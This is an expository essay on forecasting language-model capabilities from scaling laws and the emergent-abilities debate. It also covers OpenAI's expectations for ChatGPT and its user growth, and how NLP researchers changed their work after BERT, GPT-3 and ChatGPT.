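Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It did this by fitting a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the forecast as highly accurate but doesn't give the error.

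OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill, the results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a similar law:

−average of log(pass rate) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI forecast how well it would do on the HumanEval coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

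This forecast did predict an ability, but the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. Without those successes there is no pass rate to extend, so the method can't predict abilities that small models lack altogether. OpenAI published no forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in about the bottom 10%. The company also released its forecasts together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it made others that failed.

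On at least one task, Hindsight Neglect, the trend across earlier models gave the wrong prediction. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A year before GPT-4's release, Ganguli and colleagues explained why a developer could predict a model's loss and still be surprised by what the model could do. The loss is an average over a very wide range of text, and any single task is a tiny part of it, so performance on that task can change quickly while the average moves slowly. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

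Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Similarly, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

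Ganguli and colleagues also noted that people can ask a language model to do almost anything, so some of its abilities stay unknown until somebody tries them. They demonstrated this with a use they opposed, predicting which criminal defendants would offend again. A model with 52 billion parameters was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system, and it showed similar racial bias. Nobody had built the model to do this, and even accurate scaling curves for a list of benchmarks would not have revealed that it could.

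Simple arithmetic can explain many of the sudden jumps. Suppose an answer requires 30 correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³⁰. Increasing *p* from 90% to 99% raises *p*³⁰ from about 4% to 74%. In the table below, the error rate per step halves with each row.

| Steps correct | Full answers correct | Expected score out of 200 |
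|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 90% | 4% | 8 |
| 95% | 21% | 43 |
| 97.5% | 47% | 94 |
| 98.75% | 69% | 137 |
| 99.4% | 83% | 166 |

The underlying skill improves steadily, but the scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and flattens again near the maximum. Extending a straight line through the first two rows gives about 8% for the third, but the actual score is 21%. A straight line extended from the steep part soon exceeds the maximum. Real steps are not independent, since models sometimes catch their own mistakes, but the general shape is common in benchmark results.

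The best MATH score was near the bottom of such a curve when the Hypermind contest opened, which may partly explain why the entrants' forecasts were so low. Google also trained Minerva further on mathematical text and had it choose among many attempted answers. Scaling laws fitted to earlier models would not have included the gains from these methods.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One of its examples was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that its design might be the reason and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with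 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged what the task required.

The benefits of a method could be emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed to find in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the correct option first.

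Schaeffer and colleagues then tested GPT-3 models on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, performance jumped with model size. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance under right-or-wrong scoring. The small models' accuracy had looked like zero because it was too low for a short test to detect, as in the first row of the table above.

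Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks, the loss improved while accuracy was still close to chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise. They also noted that accuracy jumped on multiple-choice questions, where an answer has no intermediate steps to get wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues had made some of the jumps in multiple-choice performance disappear by using the Brier score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) objected that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose one model always gives option A a probability of 100%, and another gives each of four options 25%. Both are right a quarter of the time if the correct answers are evenly spread. But with squared errors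 summed over all four options, the first model's Brier score averages 1.5 and the second's a better 0.75. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls to a certain level and then improves, even on continuous measures.

Later work has supported both sides. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point, which scoring alone would not explain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research that attributes many supposedly new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and a model's capacity to learn from examples in its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

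Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on arithmetic, where they could show the smooth improvement directly, but their case is weaker on multiple choice. Even on arithmetic, forecasters still have to work out how the smooth measure translates into the all-or-nothing score. That score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. A threshold in the loss would help because developers can forecast the loss, but they learn where the threshold lies only after some model has crossed it.

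### Forecasting benchmark scores since 2025

Several newer methods forecast a smooth quantity, then convert it into a score. The Marin Community, an open research project, did this with a family of models called Delphi. In its notes on one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026), it reports that it registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance and was within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run. Anyone can check this forecast against the published models, unlike OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4.

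The fitting method made a large difference to forecast accuracy. The Marin Community based its forecasts on 81 small runs at seven levels of compute (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026). According to *Meta Models* (2026), its forecasts for seven larger runs had an average error of 0.018, while a standard scaling formula fitted to the same small runs was off by 0.149.

To forecast a larger model's benchmark scores, the Marin Community first predicts the probability the model will assign to the correct answers, then converts that probability into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations score near chance on the benchmarks, but the probability they assign to the correct answers rises steadily with training compute.

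van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found another way to get information from models that score near zero: they made the test easier. They showed the models part of a worked solution, hid a varying share of its words, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With half the words of the solution visible, for instance, small Delphi models that had failed at GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, scored above 7%. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so a single S-shaped surface could describe both:

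score = *F* or *L* + (*A* − *L*) × *σ*(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃), whichever is larger

In this formula, *C* is the logarithm of the training compute (or of the number of parameters), *H* is the amount of help, and *σ* is the standard S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. *A* and *L* are the curve's upper and lower limits, and *F* is the flat score of models too weak to show any progress. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

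The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast of this kind, based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute, came within 3 percentage points of that score. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the compute barely improved it. Across three benchmarks and several families of models, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. All the tests used existing models, and van Adrichem and colleagues concentrated on the cases that suit the method best, where some models in a family scored zero and others did not. The method also can't be used on problems that nobody has solved, because it requires showing the model part of a solution.

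Researchers still disagree about how far to trust forecasts based on scaling laws. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites findings that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably and that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in task performance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion and predicts accuracy directly from compute. The two views are compatible if forecasts are reliable when the training method stays fixed and less reliable when it varies.

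Scores on some tasks also don't follow any standard curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they can level off or get worse as models grow. The paper describes a neural network that learns the shapes of these curves from the records of earlier models. Across 66 tasks, its predictions had an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws.

There is less evidence about predicting the performance of agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In 2024, researchers combined public models' scores on ordinary tests into a few measures of general ability. Using these measures and data from only weaker models, they predicted how well GPT-4 had done as an agent. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest their method could extend to long agent tasks but have not tried it. Most forecasts of agent performance instead extend a trend over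 calendar time, such as the growing length of the tasks agents can finish.

### What the curves leave out

A scaling law predicts performance for a fixed way of training models, but developers keep changing how they train them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, a training run would match one that used 4 to 36 times as much compute two years earlier. A forecaster who relies on an old curve without also predicting the improvement in methods will therefore underestimate the next model.

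Much of the recent improvement comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The original scaling laws apply to that stage. Developers then train the pretrained model further on particular kinds of task and let it use more compute to reason before it answers. Ranking GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute would have put them in the wrong order on several benchmarks, including one of doctoral-level science questions. GPT-5 does better on these, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to Bengio and colleagues.

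The effect is clearest in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where they kept rising. Tools can remove the link between loss and capability entirely. A model that can use a calculator doesn't need to learn three-digit addition, so the size at which GPT-3 learned it no longer matters much.

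Scaling laws also don't show when a model will be trained or released. To estimate when a training run will use a thousand times more compute, a forecaster has to predict budgets and the supply of chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years. A company could move faster by spending more, or it could finish training early and delay the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

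A low loss does not guarantee that anyone will want the product or be able to use it. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems which match specialists in research studies often need another three to five years for approval, integration into hospitals and the training of doctors. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in February 2022 that it might be impossible to know in advance which applications would succeed. They expected companies to invest anyway, because the returns would depend on the average across many uses. Developers could not have predicted from a loss curve how many people would use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nine months later.

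## What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT, and how fast people took it up

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with almost no publicity, and more than a million people tried it within five days. The company had expected far fewer. Most evidence of what staff expected comes from interviews they gave afterwards, and their accounts differ on several points.

### From shelved project to two-week deadline

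ChatGPT began as a way to improve OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 often failed to produce what a user wanted, and one team thought conversations with people would supply the feedback needed to correct this. According to Kahn's (2023) *Fortune* article, *The inside story of ChatGPT*, the team started work in early 2022. Early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build chatbots for professionals in particular fields, but it lacked the right data to train them.

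That autumn Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot to focus on the specialised ones. They reversed the decision in November, after the specialised versions failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion drew wide attention to AI. This account comes from a *Forbes* article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

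Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* gave another reason for the reversal in a column that Picciano (2023) reprinted as *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. But some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought public feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4. In mid-November an executive told surprised staff that they had two weeks to launch, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later.

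The two explanations can both be true. After its specialised chatbots failed, OpenAI was left with a general one to release, and fear of a rival would explain why it hurried. The evidence for the fear is weaker because Roose's sources were anonymous, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke openly about the failed chatbots. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, but it told Kahn that this was a coincidence.

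The accounts conflict more directly over the testers. Brockman said that they had not embraced the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped. But in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history in *MIT Technology Review*, John Schulman, a cofounder who worked on ChatGPT, recalled that the testers had liked it. In the same article, the scientist Liam Fedus said that the private test had given the team some confidence. Schulman and Fedus may have had a later group of testers in mind.

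### What staff predicted

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. One employee described the bets in a November 2023 account quoted by Willison (2023). Many other employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that engineers prepared server capacity for 100,000 users. Engineers usually allow for more demand than they expect, which suggests that they expected fewer users than that.

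ChatGPT passed a million users with two days of the week left, so even the highest bet was too low by a factor of more than ten. The bets were single numbers, so they don't show how unsure anyone was. They were all too low, probably because the people who made them worked on the same models and had watched the same earlier chatbots fail.

Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", which matches the highest guess in the betting pool. Brockman told Kahn he had doubted whether the release would work, and he told *Forbes*, "None of us were that enamored by it." Schulman was more hopeful and had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, though not to become popular with the general public.

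Unlike the bets, these accounts are recollections, and the people giving them had some reason to play down their success. Roose reported that Altman worried too much hype could provoke regulators, and that he asked Brockman to delete a tweet announcing two million users. Still, the company's behaviour before the launch fits what its staff said later. If OpenAI had expected a hit, it would probably have told its own employees about ChatGPT and prepared more servers; ChatGPT had frequent outages in its first two months.

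### Why a familiar model became popular

ChatGPT was based on a model from GPT-3.5, a family of models that OpenAI had already offered to software developers through an API, which let them build the models into their own programs. In January 2022 the company had released InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the model is then trained to give more answers like those. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way but added examples of conversation.

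Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was more accessible and easier to use. He said it was better at working out what people meant, and they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, agreed that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier systems. The same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. He thought people were responding to a system that talked with them, was easy to reach and tried to be helpful, but he admitted that the team did not really understand why it had spread so fast.

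Nobody ran an experiment to separate the effects of free access, the chat format and the training, but earlier products offer some clues. InstructGPT could follow instructions ten months before ChatGPT and never attracted a mass audience, so this training was not enough by itself. A chat format was not enough either, since Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot a few months before ChatGPT and it had failed. ChatGPT combined a capable model with a simple chat page that anyone could use for free without writing code.

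OpenAI's staff had sensible reasons to expect less. Fedus knew that many general-purpose chatbots had failed, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. Forecasters often start from a record of similar cases, called a reference class. This one was weak because the earlier chatbots had mostly worked less well than ChatGPT. Staff were also used to the technology, and some thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model would seem boring. They were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which most of the public had never heard of.

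The same comparison shaped OpenAI's safety checks. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 also produced every kind of unwanted answer the team saw from ChatGPT, so they did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk. That judgement was reasonable for any single answer, but it did not account for how many people would use ChatGPT. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems critical, and Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would test its political views.

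### Where the figure of 100 million came from

In early February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its launch. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) spread the figure widely. UBS based it on estimates from Similarweb, an outside company that measures web traffic, not on figures from OpenAI.

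*ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reports that the UBS note put the number of visitors in January at 123 million, up 116% from the month before, which implies about 57 million in December. It also reports a Similarweb figure of 266 million "total users" since the launch. That can't be right, because December and January add up to only 180 million people even if nobody visited in both months. The larger number is probably a count of visits.

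Similarweb estimates from a sample how many people open a website. It may count someone who uses both a phone and a laptop twice, and it may count someone who finds the service overloaded and never sends a message. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, published by Similarweb, put daily visits at about 25 million at the end of January. Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's own figures gave Roose much lower numbers, more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day.

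A looser definition of a user doesn't fully explain the gap. A site can't have more visitors than visits, but Similarweb's January average of 13 million different visitors a day was more than twice the number of visits that Roose's sources reported. Either one source was badly wrong or the insiders' figures were some weeks out of date, which would matter for a site growing 3.4% a day. Willison, commenting on *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the insiders' figure much more reliable because Similarweb relied on data from some browser extensions.

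ChatGPT grew very fast on either figure. Instagram, by comparison, took almost a year to reach 10 million users. But the claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any earlier app depends on the outside estimate. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users, and OpenAI first announced 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT in November 2023, nearly a year after its launch. ChatGPT must have passed 100 million monthly users before then, since many people use a service in a given month but not in a given week, but OpenAI's public figures do not show how much earlier.

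### What the surveys measure

Company counts can't show what share of a population uses AI, because one person may have several accounts and many people use a rival's product. In August 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming began asking about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in the Real-Time Population Survey, which is nationally representative of Americans aged 18 to 64. Employed respondents say whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job. Those who say yes to either count as users, no matter how often they use it.

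The first results showed that 39.4% of these adults used it. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report that the economists compared this with about 20% for the internet after two years and for personal computers after three. The comparison favours AI in two ways. A family in the early 1980s had to buy a computer, while people in 2022 could open ChatGPT on a phone they already owned. The comparison also measures AI adoption from the release of ChatGPT, and measuring from GPT-3 in 2020 would double the time taken.

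The economists' later publications give a higher figure for August 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) puts use in that month at 45%, and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a rise to 54.6% in 2025 on the later series. Comparing the first published result with the latest one therefore overstates the growth by more than five percentage points.

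By May 2026, 62% of working-age adults used it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Nearly 90% of these users said they used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, which is roughly 56% and 15% of working-age adults. Two accurate headlines based on the same data could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of about four.

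The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, as EMARKETER reports in *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Pew's figure covers only chatbots and includes people over 64, who use AI less.

Figures for work vary even more. In February 2026 the polling company Gallup found that half of American employees used AI in their jobs, though only 13% did so daily, according to Tom's Hardware. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used AI for work in November 2025, based on the Real-Time Population Survey, and that about 18% of firms used it at the end of that year, based on Census Bureau data. The share of firms can be much lower than the share of workers because most firms are small and employees can use chatbots their firm hasn't adopted.

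### A billion users, seven months late

OpenAI's published counts of weekly users show how ChatGPT grew after its first year:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

At its developer conference in September, OpenAI described the last figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which left it unclear whether all of them used ChatGPT. On 2 November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT itself had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's Chinese technology report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Some of the growth has come from poorer countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that use has risen fastest in Africa and Asia, relative to its level in July 2023.

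Outside estimates of chatbot use are still rough and can be too high or too low. In May 2026 the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Google's chatbot, Gemini, had 662 million monthly users, while Google claimed 900 million, as The News in Data reports in *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In early 2023 the outside estimate for ChatGPT was far above the insiders' number.

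This time OpenAI overestimated ChatGPT's growth. It had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million in late February 2026, so it was probably at least 10% short at the end of December. OpenAI may have set the goal partly to motivate its staff, in which case it wasn't the company's median forecast. Even so, the miss was much smaller than the one in 2022. By 2025 OpenAI had at least two years of its own user data to extrapolate from, whereas before the launch it had only a few testers and the record of other companies' chatbots.

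### Surprise about capability and surprise about demand

Minerva's score on MATH in June 2022 surprised forecasters, who had thought a system was unlikely to do so well so soon. OpenAI's staff knew what ChatGPT could do, but its first week surprised them because they had misjudged how many people would want it. Much of the public was surprised by what ChatGPT could do, because they had never tried a modern language model, even though similar ones had been available to developers for months.

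The two kinds of surprise should change forecasts in different ways. Someone who badly underestimated MATH scores should expect faster technical progress in future. Someone who already knew GPT-3.5 well and underestimated ChatGPT's audience learned something about the public, but little about when machines would be able to do harder tasks. This distinction affects how to interpret the expert surveys, where the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Some respondents may have been catching up with abilities that already existed, while others may have been reacting to GPT-4, a real technical advance released between the two surveys. The results don't distinguish between these groups.

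Demand can also affect the capabilities of later models. Conversations with users gave OpenAI training data for new models, and paying customers and investors could fund computing power. In January 2023, less than two months after the launch, Microsoft expanded its partnership with OpenAI in a deal that included up to $10 billion in new capital.

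## How language researchers changed their work after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind machine translation and question-answering systems, worked with language models before almost anyone else. Yet Google's BERT in 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 surprised many of them. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about this period. The group is too small to show how common each reaction was, and they were looking back from about 2025, but many of them describe what they expected as well as what happened.

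### Transformers and BERT

In the summer of 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. One of its inventors presented it to academics in New York and stressed that the design used no insights from language. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls that the audience dismissed it as a set of hacks. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, was on a research team that considered transformers that summer and decided they were a passing fad.

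Nazneen Rajani, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas, remembers her reading group thinking that the transformer paper might be a turning point, while her supervisor, Ray Mooney, was unimpressed. Mooney still considers the transformer conceptually wrong as a model of how to process language, but he told Quanta that he had missed how much a wrong model could do with enough training data.

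BERT, a transformer that anyone could download, came out in October 2018 and soon broke records on many language tests. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, recalls that researchers abandoned many projects and that scores rose much faster than expected, so people rushed to build harder benchmarks. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, remembers her group deciding it had to work on BERT because everyone else was. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, cited BERT. No other paper had reached 30% in a single year.

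Researchers could keep working on the same tasks with BERT because they could adapt it to one task at a time, but GPT-3 made some of those tasks seem solved.

### GPT-3 and the dissertation test

GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, and a user could give it a new task in a few lines of ordinary English. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access in 2020 and tried it on problems from his recent doctoral students' dissertations. He concluded he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, which gave him what he calls a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford expected GPT-3 to fail his logic questions and planned to show his group that it had only memorised its answers, but after several attempts he told them he had been wrong.

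Other researchers had reasons to avoid working on GPT-3, a private product that they had to pay to use and could not fully inspect. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalls that colleagues disapproved of papers mainly about GPT-3. Rogers gave up a plan for another benchmark because running GPT-3 on it felt like testing a company's product for free.

Researchers were also arguing over whether language models understood anything. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of text could never learn its meaning. A researcher could accept this and still expect the models to take over most of the field's standard tasks, but McCoy and others remember pressure to be either for or against large language models as a whole.

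The scientific objections to GPT-3 were reasonable, since nobody can fully reproduce an experiment on a system that its owner controls. But researchers who avoided the strongest models had less chance to learn what those models could do. This may partly explain why ChatGPT shocked so many people in a field where, according to the NLP Community Metasurvey, few believed that scaling alone would solve the important problems.

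### The winter of 2022

EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), met about a week after ChatGPT's release. Iz Beltagy of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI recalls people there asking what they could still work on and whether this would be the last NLP conference. In his view, many of the problems researchers had been working on disappeared in a day. McCoy says researchers were used to a rival beating them to a result, but ChatGPT made entire types of research impractical or uninteresting for academics.

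Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, reorganised its research almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. Rajani, who worked there, had just given a keynote at EMNLP when Thomas Wolf, a cofounder and her manager, asked for an urgent call and told her the company had dismissed some of the research team. The rest would work either on pretraining new models or on training existing ones to follow instructions, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. Until then, Rajani says, most of the researchers had chosen their own projects. She then helped reproduce ChatGPT's methods in open-source software and later founded a company. This is one employee's account, and it doesn't show whether Hugging Face had been considering the change before ChatGPT.

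The Allen Institute also changed direction. Beltagy says that ChatGPT revealed a huge gap between OpenAI and everyone else, and that he and his colleagues immediately began planning to build a large model from scratch. The result was OLMo, a fully open language model released in 2024.

Doctoral students had less freedom to adjust, because they had to choose thesis problems that they expected to remain unsolved and worth solving for several years. Liam Dugan, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, says that many who had already begun their dissertations had to change direction sharply because a language model could now solve their problem. Some formed support groups. Dugan knew of nobody who left, though some students lost interest and did less work. One of Mooney's students considered dropping out but decided to stay.

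### Why some were less surprised

Callison-Burch did not predict ChatGPT either, but he says GPT-3 had prepared him for it. Bowman had seen signs even earlier. After BERT, he often checked the results that teams submitted to a public benchmark ranking, and he noticed that more and more of the gains came from old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale. He asked what would happen if the trend continued for a few more years, while most people around him assumed that transformers would need a new breakthrough to get much better than BERT.

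Bowman also wrote down some of his concerns before the outcome was known. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argued that NLP researchers had reacted to hype by playing down their field's successes, which had led to false or misleading claims about what the best systems could not do. He warned that this also made the field less able to prepare for much larger advances. When he introduced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI risk, he wrote that most active researchers seemed not to know the arguments about that risk, or not to connect them with language models.

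Bowman told Quanta that the industry teams behind the early work on scaling had little contact with academic NLP. Academics could read their papers, but the two groups rarely talked and came to different views of what was happening. Bowman's success in extrapolating trends is weak evidence that the method works in general, because Quanta chose its interviewees after ChatGPT had succeeded.

### A cycle older than language models

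Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during the study. The interviews averaged 58 minutes and began with how the field had changed during each person's career. The team labelled the themes in each interview, revising the labels as new themes appeared. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, and most worked in North America. All had at least three relevant publications, which left out beginners and people who had quit before publishing much.

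Participants described a cycle that had repeated since the 1980s. After an important paper, researchers hurry to apply its method to every task they can find. Gururaja and colleagues call this the exploit phase. The work is easy to publish and likely to succeed, but participants gave it little prestige. Once the obvious applications run out, more people study the method's flaws, costs and inner workings, or try something different. This explore phase often produces the next important method.

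The interviewees disagreed about whether the field was in a phase of exploration or exploitation in 2023. Most saw the rush to apply ChatGPT to one task after another as exploitation. Several also put making models larger in that category, because it seemed to them a reliable way to improve results. A minority thought scaling had become exploration, because it was difficult engineering and produced unexpected abilities. If experienced researchers cannot agree on which phase they are in, the cycle is not much use for predicting when the next breakthrough will come.

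The phases may also overlap more than the description suggests. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, found that the number of such papers rose sharply from 2023 and that their topics shifted in the second quarter of that year. Many researchers were therefore studying the new models' flaws while others were still applying them.

Some changes were unlike anything the interviewees had seen in their careers. Researchers had spent about 20 years improving scores at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, while newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months. Far more people also relied on the same few models and software libraries. This helped newcomers, who could produce results within weeks instead of six months, but it meant that unconventional methods took comparatively more effort to try.

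### What was left to work on

In 2023, 22 members of a University of Michigan laboratory, most of them students, responded to the question people had asked at EMNLP by listing 45 research directions in 14 areas. For *Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023), they wrote ideas on sticky notes, grouped them and had small teams develop each theme. Each direction had to be rich enough for a doctoral thesis, affordable for a university and possible without paying for a company's model. They left out building language models and tasks such as summarisation, where the models were still weak but already in use.

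The list's section on complex reasoning is now the most outdated. Ignat and colleagues wrote that language models often made obvious mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and they included reasoning among the areas the models could not solve. By 2025 AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, and in 2026 they were solving famous open problems in mathematics. One remedy on the list, connecting models to calculators and other tools, did become common.

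Research on problems caused by a lack of data has held up better, because a larger model does not supply data that nobody has collected. These problems include translation for languages with little written material, sign language and some medical uses. As an example of what is missing, Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta that a system can translate a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie into Hindi, but most people in India don't know what one is.

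Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, looked to an earlier shock for guidance. In 2005 Franz Och of Google told a machine translation workshop that his team had greatly improved its system mainly by training it on more text, eventually more than a trillion words. Each doubling of the text improved accuracy by about the same amount. One of the paper's four authors was there and remembers established academics worrying about their grant applications and students about their unfinished theses.

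The gap between Google and the universities lasted about eight years. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware clearly won the annual contest for translation into English, helped by a new program that stored and searched language models efficiently. Neural networks then overtook the older methods, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Saphra and colleagues conclude that differences in scale are temporary. They advise researchers to work on efficiency, languages and subjects with little data, better ways to measure quality, and methods that might suit future hardware.

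Their advice about measurement has held up well, since the leading models soon scored too high on tests such as MATH for the results to show which model was better. Human ratings are not a simple replacement, because judges in the translation contests had already contradicted one another and sometimes preferred fluent text to accurate text.

The claim that gaps in scale are temporary is harder to assess. The universities caught up partly because Google's lead stopped growing. Each further gain required twice as much text, so well-funded teams looked for improvements elsewhere. Computing power doubled about every two years, a roughly 16-fold increase over the eight years. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a rate that produces a 16-fold increase in less than two years. Saphra and colleagues knew that growth was much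 faster this time and warned that history does not always repeat itself.

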